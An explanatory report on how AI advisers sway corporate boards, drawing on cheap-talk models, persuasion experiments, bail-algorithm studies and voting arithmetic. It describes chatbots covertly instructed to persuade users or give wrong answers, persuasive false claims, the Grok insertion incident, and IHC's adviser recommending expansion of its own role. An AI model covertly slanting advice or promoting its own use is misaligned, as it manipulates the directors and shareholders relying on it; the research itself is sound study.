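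The adviser can credibly send two vague messages, "low" if the right budget is below $30 million and "high" if it is above. The board responds with the middle of the range, $15 million or $65 million. When the right budget is exactly $30 million, the adviser wants $40 million, which is $25 million away from either response. If the right budget is lower, the adviser prefers $15 million, and if it is higher, the adviser prefers $65 million, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

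For a bias b, the dividing point is

c = 1/2 − 2b

which gives 0.3 when b is 0.1. A third message cannot work, because each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. Three ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale that is only 1 long. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages fail and the adviser has no influence at all.

The adviser doesn't get the larger budgets it wants, either. The board spends 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 65 = $50 million on average, the same as it would spend with no advice. The advice still cuts the board's typical error (the root mean square) from about $29 million to $18 million, though an unbiased adviser would have cut it to zero.

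All this assumes that the board knows about the bias. A board that believed a biased adviser was impartial would accept its figures and overspend by $10 million on almost every project. An AI adviser's influence therefore depends partly on whether people notice its bias and discount what it tells them.

A slant can also be hard to spot because the adviser agrees with the board about almost everything. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser that shares the board's view of the projects but ignores the value of choosing none of them. The adviser then leans towards projects that look better to the board, even when another project would be better for both the adviser and the board. A company that buys an AI system to find acquisitions could accidentally create this bias if nobody tells the system to treat walking away as a good result.

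### What summaries do to their readers

Boards now use AI mainly for summaries and minutes. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much a summary changes the reader's judgement. They showed 278 people in the United States the seller's description of four products, including a camera and a changing table. Participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. Wang and colleagues used Amazon's real AI summaries and made opposite versions by changing only the judgements, so "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

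On average, a summary moved ratings 0.64 points in its own direction. The estimated shift was 0.89 points when people read the summary before the reviews and 0.39 when they read it after. When read first, an unfavourable summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a favourable one raised them by 0.3. The sellers' descriptions were already favourable, which may have left less room for praise to raise the ratings. Papers that recommend a project are often favourable too, so a warning in an AI summary could have more effect than an endorsement.

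The reviews were about as influential in either position, and when they conflicted with the summary, people moved further towards the reviews. Reading the original documents can therefore correct a slanted summary. But directors may not read them, because board papers can run to hundreds of pages, while participants had only four reviews to read. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which people who saw an AI summary of search results were less likely to click on the links below it.

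Participants were poor judges of what influenced them. They consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. A director who says the summary was only a starting point may be sincere but mistaken.

A larger experiment found smaller shifts on subjects where people are more likely to have an opinion already. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health questions. Compared with no summary, summaries that stressed benefits moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and those that stressed harms moved them by 0.27 the other way. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle.

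But when summaries changed people's attitudes, they did not always change support for related policies. Summaries of harms reduced that support by 0.23 standard deviations, while summaries of benefits had no detectable effect. An AI summary might similarly improve directors' opinion of a market without making them more eager to enter it.

Researchers slanted the summaries on purpose in both experiments, but slant can also arise unintentionally. Wang and colleagues describe work by Govers and others in which AI summaries of polarised online discussions led readers to believe that the discussions were balanced. A summary of what managers think of a merger could hide a bitter split in the same way. Wang and colleagues also cite research that found AI summaries of search results relied too heavily on certain sources.

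Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than errors. If a system condenses 300 pages into three, a director can check any sentence against the passage it came from, but has to read all 300 pages to find out what the system left out.

### Writing with an AI assistant

AI can also influence the people who write the papers. In the two experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about contested subjects such as the death penalty. Some had an AI assistant that offered to complete their sentences with arguments for one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that these people ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale. This included people who accepted none of its suggestions.

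The assistant had more effect than the same suggestions shown as static text, so some of its influence seems to come from people working the arguments into their own writing. Roughly three quarters of the people it helped called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants in an earlier experiment also did not notice that the assistant was biased.

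Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. This challenges the reassuring part of the cheap-talk model, in which a board that knows the bias corrects for it. However, the board in the model knows the bias's exact size and direction, while a general warning leaves people to guess both. Directors who learned that a system overestimates revenue by 10% would know more exactly what to correct.

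An executive who uses a biased AI assistant to draft a board paper may come to share its bias. The directors then hear the biased view from a colleague who sincerely holds it, and they may not realise it came from an AI system. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help. An executive could do the same, but directors who see only the finished paper could not tell.

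### What conversation adds

IHC's directors can also question Aiden aloud, and conversation generally persuades people more than a written message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political questions with language models instructed to change their minds. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

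The largest comparison with skilled people, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They moved about 12.9 points towards the AI system's side after a text conversation with it, compared with 8.3 points after one with an elite competitive debater and 4.7 after one with an ordinary member of the public. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

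The AI systems' advantage came from volume, with about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a system to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Knowing more about the issue gave people only modest protection in this experiment. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Directors should get some protection from knowing their company better than the public knows most policies.

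Most of the effect fades. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen to 1.9 points among the people Hackenburg and colleagues could survey again. In the British conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Even a short-lived effect may be enough to influence a board's decision, because directors often vote within days of reading the board papers and cannot easily undo an acquisition if they change their minds months later.

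Persuading someone of an opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. In experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not change behaviour most, and giving people more information helped mainly with opinions. Voting on a board is an act with consequences, so shifts on an opinion scale do not translate directly into votes.

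The strongest reason to doubt all these results is that researchers paid people to have the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue quietly, when relevant, against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

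The hidden instruction rarely had a chance to work, because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the group never encountered it. This explains only part of the result, since the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else has a much weaker effect than a discussion of the subject itself.

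Directors must consider whatever is on the agenda, so an adviser in a boardroom does not face this obstacle. In a second experiment, closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. This suggests that an adviser consulted on an agenda item could have several times the influence of a chatbot looking for a chance to raise the subject, though probably less than one that argues openly.

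In the eight-week experiment, users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to think that it was trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. Members of the public can switch chatbots, but a director who distrusts the company's chosen system still receives the papers it helped to prepare.

### Whose influence it is

When a board follows an AI adviser, the influence may belong to several parties. A developer trains the underlying model. Whoever builds the product writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before any question from a director. Someone at the company chooses which documents and databases the system can use. Changing the model, the system prompt or the sources, while keeping the other two the same, separates one party's influence from the others'.

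Several experiments already do this. Velez and colleagues gave both groups the same models and changed only the instructions, so the shift in opinion measures the influence of whoever writes the instructions. Wang and colleagues changed the order in which people saw the same material, which the screen's designer decides in a real product. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. That difference mostly reflects how their developers built them.

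Some influence would remain even if nobody tried to use it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, points out that apparently neutral models have political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to present some arguments and examples instead of others. If nobody planned the resulting slant, a search for the person responsible would find no one, but the slant would still change the board's decisions.

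Deliberate control can be simple. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Millions of people could see this and compare the answers they got. A board's system has perhaps a dozen users, who question it in private about confidential matters, so a subtler change could go unnoticed for much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to AI suppliers even if all users had equal access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models argue for.

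IHC's adviser shows how close these parties can be. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chaired IHC in 2024, when G42 was developing Aiden Insight with Microsoft. Elbahrawy (2024), in *UAE’s biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft*, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon controlled a $1.5 trillion business empire that included both G42 and IHC. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* names him as G42's chairman and Microsoft as a minority shareholder.

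The same person therefore controlled both the company that received the advice and the firm that first built the adviser. In the cheap-talk model, this should make the adviser's bias small relative to Sheikh Tahnoon's own interests. But IHC is listed and has other shareholders. If it overpaid an AI firm in Sheikh Tahnoon's empire, the money would stay within the empire, while the other shareholders would bear part of the cost. On such a deal, an adviser from G42 would have no conflict of interest with the controlling owner but a serious one with the other shareholders.

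Aleria, the later developer, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. IHC (2025) listed a stronger focus on information technology and AI among the second version's recommendations. Aiden also proposed integrating its own insights across IHC's governance through "aleria’s collaborative ecosystem". Aleria stands to gain from that advice, whoever owns the company. The advice therefore warrants some scepticism, as it would if a human consultant told the board to use more of the consultant's services.

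This doesn't show that anyone slanted the system. IHC was already investing in AI, and any developer's model might have given the same advice after reading its strategy documents. A publicist may also have chosen which recommendations to announce. IHC could learn more by giving the same first-quarter results to another supplier's model, with instructions written by IHC's own staff, and checking whether that model also recommended expanding the adviser's role.

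Even that test would not remove the influence of the underlying data. Reddy (2024), in *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*, quotes the company as saying that the system is "deeply integrated with IHC's internal data". Managers at the subsidiaries presumably supply much of that data. If one of them records a recurring loss as a one-off, every model that reads the accounts will start from the same mistake, and directors who compare two systems may take their agreement as confirmation.

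## How far decision-makers follow AI advice

An adviser that prepares a board's papers can also recommend a decision. Nobody has measured how often directors on a real board defer to an adviser, but researchers have measured this, or something close to it, among puzzle-solvers, shop managers, doctors and judges.

### Human advice as a baseline

People give another person's advice some weight, but usually less than their own opinion. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets on the weight of advice, with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested neither high nor low quality, 48% when the adviser seemed good, and 32% when the adviser seemed poor.

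The difference in how far decision-makers follow good and poor advisers is surprisingly small. Adviser quality was still the only characteristic in the analysis that predicted the weight of advice independently of the others.

If two people are equally good at estimating and make independent errors, each should move 50% of the way towards the other. By that standard, people take too little advice. Groups take even less, but they have a better reason, because their estimate already combines several opinions. If seven directors have pooled their estimates, an equally good adviser should get only an eighth of the weight, or 12.5%. If the adviser's typical error is half of a director's, its estimate should count as much as four of theirs, which gives it 4/(4 + 7) = 36% of the weight. Directors who have all read the same papers will share some errors, so an independent adviser should get more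 weight than these figures.

Early studies of machine advice seemed to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction known as *algorithm aversion*. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Both findings can be true if people expect a lot from machines and are disappointed when the machines err.

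### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people adopt a language model's mistakes. In their first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

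Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

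The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. A control group without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants who had the chatbot solved only 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore spoiled

(45.8 − 31.5) / 45.8 = 31%

of the answers that would otherwise have been right. Correct advice raised accuracy to 71.0%, which means that it fixed 46% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. These figures are closer to the following rate in the board model, and they include people who had the chatbot but did not consult it.

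Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% in the control group, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery for more, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those without payment or feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny.

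Their own data also support a less encouraging reading. Each participant answered one puzzle without the chatbot:

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Share of correct answers lost | 28% | 29% |

Payment and feedback made people much better at the puzzles, which also helped them reject wrong answers. But with or without payment and feedback, the chatbot's mistakes led people to fail about the same share of the puzzles they could have solved alone. The comparison is rough because each person attempted only one puzzle unaided.

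Advice had a smaller effect when it was only a label and people had already made their own estimate. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI system then labelled the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 revisions, estimates moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the recommendation.

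Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a view they held firmly. They hardly changed them when they already leaned clearly the same way as the AI, and a recommendation of "over 21" had no detectable effect on those who already put the chance of that above about 62%. The pattern was the same whether or not participants knew how accurate the system was. In a boardroom, a recommendation to approve a deal might therefore mostly affect its opponents. A director whose confidence in the deal rises from 10% to 30% would still vote against it, but might not argue as hard.

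Boards can also postpone a decision because they know too little. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice made people less willing to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. The agreement rate would not show this effect if the board would have made no decision without the advice.

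### Records of real use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Users chose what to discuss in these conversations, whereas experiments assign people tasks. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead users to act against their own values.

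Severe cases of this kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and appeared to send the assistant's messages word for word. A few later regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more often than to conversations in general.

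The low rate reported by Sharma and colleagues measures potential harm, not how often people follow the assistant. They note that deferring can be sensible, and someone who follows good advice on a spreadsheet would not appear in their figures. They also usually could not see what users did after the conversation. The finding most relevant to boards is that some people hand over decisions about what they value as well as questions of fact. Whether to close a profitable but polluting factory is partly a decision about values.

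### Judges who keep the final say

American courts have long used algorithms whose recommendations officials are free to reject. Most of these algorithms simply add up points for factors such as age and previous convictions to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court.

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders who scored just above and just below the cut-off. The two groups were almost identical, but only those below it received a recommendation for an alternative to prison or jail. The recommendation lowered their chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points and shortened their sentences by about 23%.

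Judges still rejected more than half of these recommendations, and they were consistently more lenient toward young defendants than the algorithm advised. Young people reoffend more and so have higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The algorithm only predicted crime, while the judges also considered how much a person was to blame. Directors who care about the towns around their factories may similarly reject the advice of a system that ranks the factories by profit.

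Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. In the study's 2024 published version, they add that if judges had strictly followed the scores, incarceration would have fallen overall, but young people would have received longer sentences.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner measure of deference. Judges there decide whether an arrested person must deposit money (cash bail) or can go home on a written promise to return (a signature bond). In a random subset of cases, the judge saw a risk assessment with a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the algorithm's recommendations in both groups, since they could calculate the recommendation even where the judge had not seen it:

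| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the algorithm chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the algorithm in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. Showing the recommendation reduced disagreement from 30.1% to 24.5%, which implies a following rate of

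(30.1 − 24.5) / 30.1 = 19%

The recommendation affected who had to pay cash bail but hardly changed how many people did, with cash bail imposed in 25.2% of cases in one group and 25.6% in the other. It also did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

The effect was larger in Kentucky, where judges could already find out whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases on either side of the high-risk cut-off before and after the change, adjusting for judges who had not previously looked at the risk levels. It found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%.

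Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that the release followed official advice. In minor cases where the defendant had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even though judges learned nothing new from the risk level, so they were probably not just responding to information about risk. However, they may also have been deferring to the legislature that wrote the recommendation, and a private company's AI adviser would not have that authority.

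Dyevre (2026) reviews this literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. These tools mostly give a score or a one-line recommendation. A current language model can also explain its reasoning and answer a judge's objections, so officials may follow its advice more than the court studies suggest.

### What makes people follow or refuse

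A recommendation could protect a board from blame, as it apparently did Kentucky's judges. If directors approve an acquisition against an AI adviser's warning and it fails, the minutes will show that they ignored the warning. If they follow the warning and miss a good deal, few people will ever notice. Directors who worry about blame will therefore follow advice to reject a deal more readily than advice to approve one. Having to explain why they departed from the advice could strengthen this tendency. Kentucky's judges had to give such explanations, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, and the requirement began at the same time as the recommendations, so its separate effect is unknown.

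**Workload.** The evidence is mixed on whether people defer more to advice when they are busy. The fashion retailer Zara gave its managers a system that recommended prices for clearance sales. A pilot had raised revenue by almost 6%, yet managers often ignored the recommendations after the full launch in 2010. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that managers in countries where Zara owned the shops departed from the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set. Managers in franchise countries showed a weak tendency to depart from them less often.

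A likely explanation is that busy people do whatever takes the least effort. Zara's managers had an old rule of thumb, based on how soon stock would run out, that reduced the number of separate prices they had to set. The old rule was easier for some managers, and the system was easier for others. For a director with 300 pages to read, having a chatbot summarise them is probably the easiest option apart from approving whatever the chief executive proposes.

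Shaw and Nave also found no clear effect of time pressure on how often people adopted the AI's wrong answers. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without a limit. When they pooled all three experiments, time pressure did appear to increase surrender to the AI, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be tiny.

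Participants who scored lower on a short intelligence test followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often, presumably because they found the puzzles harder to check. Participants who said they trusted AI also followed the wrong answers more often. Directors are probably good at puzzles, but few can check a biotechnology company's valuation unaided, so they may be in a similar position to the lower-scoring participants when they read one.

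In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied managers who could adjust sales forecasts, using two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching to an AI system. Managers made larger corrections after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor forecasts from a traditional model, which supports the idea that high expectations cause algorithm aversion. They adjusted less as the system improved, which shows that a good record can win back trust.

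People can notice some errors without a long record of the adviser's performance. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied staff at a child-abuse hotline who used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some scores incorrectly. After staff began using the software, their decisions moved closer to the scores, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They evidently used other information they had about the family.

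Experts may give AI less weight than its accuracy deserves. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infections, then a test result described as either an AI prediction or the result of a dipstick, a familiar chemical strip. Both were equally accurate, but doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI prediction. About a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI prediction. They used less technology in their clinics but otherwise practised much like the others, so their resistance seems to reflect habit more than superior skill.

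The doctors who did use the AI made a different mistake by treating its prediction and a second signal as independent evidence, even when the second signal added no new information. A director could do the same with a summary and a recommendation that both come from one set of accounts.

In four experiments with 3,600 Americans, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) found that investors changed their expectations of returns less when an analyst's forecast used AI. Those who knew more about AI responded more to these forecasts. If this holds in boardrooms, AI's influence could grow as directors become more familiar with it, even if its advice doesn't improve.

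The people who design how a system presents its advice can change its influence without changing its analysis. Zara added a measure of revenue to the screen of its pricing system so that managers could see what the system was designed to maximise. This alone did not lead them to follow more recommendations. When the company also gave managers a reference point for judging the number, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. The company did not change the calculation behind the prices.

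### When following is the right choice

*Automation bias* means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Following wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias by itself, because a person who always follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time will adopt a mistake in 10% of cases and may still do better than by deciding alone. Shaw and Nave's participants did have evidence against the wrong answers, since they could have found the errors with a minute of arithmetic. Directors often cannot check a forecast of next year's oil price in this way.

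A person is justified in deferring to an adviser if, given everything the person knows, the adviser is more likely to be right than they are. A hypothetical example is a physician who is right in 40% of hard cases when working alone and a diagnostic system that is right in 80%.

Suppose the two disagree about a patient, and exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the relevant probabilities are:

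- the system is right and the physician wrong: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- the physician is right and the system wrong: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

The system is therefore right in 0.48 / 0.56 = 86% of such disagreements. A physician who overruled it without a special reason would lose six correct diagnoses for each one gained.

An adviser can therefore gain influence just by getting better. A careful physician should follow this system in most disagreements, so its advice would determine most disputed diagnoses even if the physician had no automation bias and the system had no authority to diagnose. Likewise, an adviser that became that much better than a board's directors would determine most of the decisions on which they disagreed.

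Some people can still improve on a good algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large sample of bail cases in which judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. For 90% of the judges, overruling the algorithm made decisions worse than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rate. Most judges did no better than if they had rejected recommendations at random.

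The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and they relied more on relevant facts it did not use, such as drug problems. The weaker judges released fewer people after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Knowing that a target company's chief engineer is about to resign is a good reason for a director to overrule an AI adviser that lacks that information, but being upset about last year's failed acquisition is not.

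In Dane County, by contrast, the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in about a quarter, and many of the extra recommendations concerned people who would have caused no trouble. The two results can be reconciled because Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at equal release rates. An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend too much caution. Similarly, a board's AI adviser might rank acquisitions well but set the threshold for approval too high or too low. Directors could then sensibly follow its ranking and reject its recommendation.

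People who are free to overrule a useful system do not always judge correctly when to do so. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a parts retailer whose managers overrode a model's stocking recommendations about 48% of the time. Their choice to follow or override the model was right in only 53% of decisions.

### From individuals to boards

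If each of the seven directors in the earlier model independently deferred to an adviser on 19% of decisions, the following rate in Dane County, the board's decisions would match the adviser's recommendations 82% of the time. The match rate was 72% for an adviser that everyone ignored and 79% for one with a vote. A following rate that seems small for a single judge could therefore give an adviser slightly more influence over a board than a vote would.

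This conclusion is fragile. An adviser matches a voting member's influence if directors defer to it about 14% of the time, but that threshold rises to about 26% if all seven defer on the same decisions. The Dane County data are also consistent with rates from about 6% to 32%. The puzzle experiment's rates of 31% and 46% exceed both thresholds, but its participants had little at stake and no colleagues to consult.

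Discussion could protect a board from bad advice when one director can prove the right answer to the others. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, a director who works out that the ball costs 5 cents will quickly convince the rest. Few board decisions have an answer that can be proved this way. A director who only suspects that an AI system's forecast is too optimistic has to persuade colleagues who may have found the system's explanation convincing.

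Directors also get much less feedback than most of the people in these studies. Zara's managers could see within days whether a price had worked, and the retailer's planners could compare each forecast with actual sales. A board may wait five years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake, and even then it will not know how the alternative would have turned out. Algorithm aversion sets in when people see an algorithm make a mistake, so directors could trust a poor adviser on long-term strategy for years. Even a good adviser might be unable to prove in that time that it deserved their trust.

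## One adviser serving many voters

A board can make worse decisions when all its directors consult the same AI adviser, even if each director has good reason to trust it. A majority vote corrects a director's mistake only when most of the others don't share it, and directors who consult the same system tend to make the same mistakes.

### Better votes, worse decisions

In the earlier model, each of the seven directors is right 70% of the time, and the adviser is right 80% of the time. A board that ignores the adviser is right 87.4% of the time, so it is already more accurate than the adviser, even though each director is less accurate.

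Now let each director independently defer to the adviser on half of decisions. When the adviser is right, the board is right 98.8% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. When the adviser is wrong, only a director who doesn't defer can vote correctly, so each director does so with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. At least four directors then vote correctly just 20.0% of the time. The board's overall accuracy is

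0.8 × 0.988 + 0.2 × 0.200 = 0.830

Each director's own votes improve from 70% right to 75%, but the board's accuracy falls from 87% to 83% because the directors have lost much of their ability to correct each other's mistakes.

The damage comes from the directors sharing one adviser. If each director had a separate adviser, equally good and with independent errors, each would still vote correctly 75% of the time, but the board would be right 92.9% of the time.

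| How the directors use the advice | Board's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| They ignore it | 87.4% |
| Each defers to a shared adviser on 11% of decisions | 88.1% |
| Each defers to a shared adviser on 50% of decisions | 83.0% |
| All always defer to a shared adviser | 80.0% |
| The shared adviser votes in place of one director, and nobody defers | 89.2% |
| They vote on their own views, and the shared adviser settles four-to-three splits | 90.6% |
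| Each defers to a separate adviser on 50% of decisions | 92.9% |

A little deference to a shared adviser makes the board more accurate. Accuracy peaks when each director defers on about 11% of decisions, and the board does worse than it would without advice only when that rate exceeds about 23%. The 19% following rate from the Dane County bail trial would therefore help this board slightly, while the 31% and 46% rates from the puzzle experiment would harm it.

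The result also reverses if the adviser is accurate enough. When directors defer half the time, the board gains if the adviser is right more than about 85.5% of the time. A board of weaker directors can gain from a less accurate adviser. If each director is right only 60% of the time, the board alone is right 71% of the time, and deferring half the time to the 80% adviser raises this to 80%. A board deciding how far to rely on a system should therefore compare the system's accuracy with the board's own record, which is a harder test than comparing it with a typical director's.

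The model probably overstates how well a board decides without AI. Real directors read the same papers and often have similar careers, so their errors overlap even without AI, and a shared adviser reduces their independence less than the model implies.

Using the adviser to settle close splits works well because all seven directors first vote on their own judgement. Boards that reportedly used AI to break a stalemate may therefore have lost less accuracy than a board whose members each asked the same system before voting.

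### Committees in a laboratory

*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) reports an experiment very close to this calculation. Committees of seven or fifteen people voted on which of two boxes contained a prize. Each member received a private clue that was right 65% of the time. In some sessions, all members also saw one shared clue that was right 70% of the time. They voted for 60 rounds without talking to each other.

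When the two clues disagreed, members of seven-person committees voted with the shared clue 65% of the time, and members of fifteen-person committees 69% of the time. To make their committee as accurate as possible, they should have followed their private clue in at least 94% of these cases. The majority agreed with the shared clue in 97.8% of decisions by committees of seven and in every decision by committees of fifteen.

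Committees of fifteen were right 82.8% of the time without the shared clue and 70.0% with it. In committees of seven, accuracy was 70.0% without the clue and 73.9% with it, which is not a significant difference. Members of the small committees without a shared clue had often voted against their own clue for no good reason, so those committees had less accuracy to lose. The comparison for large committees includes only three committees without a shared clue.

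Many participants didn't realise how much accuracy they were giving up. Kawamura and Vlaseros asked some of them whether a computer should vote according to the shared clue, which was right 70% of the time, or follow the majority of all fifteen private clues, which would be right 89% of the time. Of the 45 people who answered after voting with the more accurate shared clue, 60% preferred that the computer use the shared clue.

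In another version, the researchers explained the shared information once at the start instead of showing it on every voting screen. Members of fifteen-person committees then followed their private clue 60% of the time when it conflicted with the shared information, up from 31%, but the majority still matched the shared information 92% of the time. Even when voters are fairly independent, their majority can therefore agree with a shared source almost always.

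*Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (2016) shows in theory that even truthful recommendations can worsen a group's decision if one expert has a larger audience than the others. A company that gives all its directors the same AI system creates an extreme version of this imbalance.

### Proxy advisers

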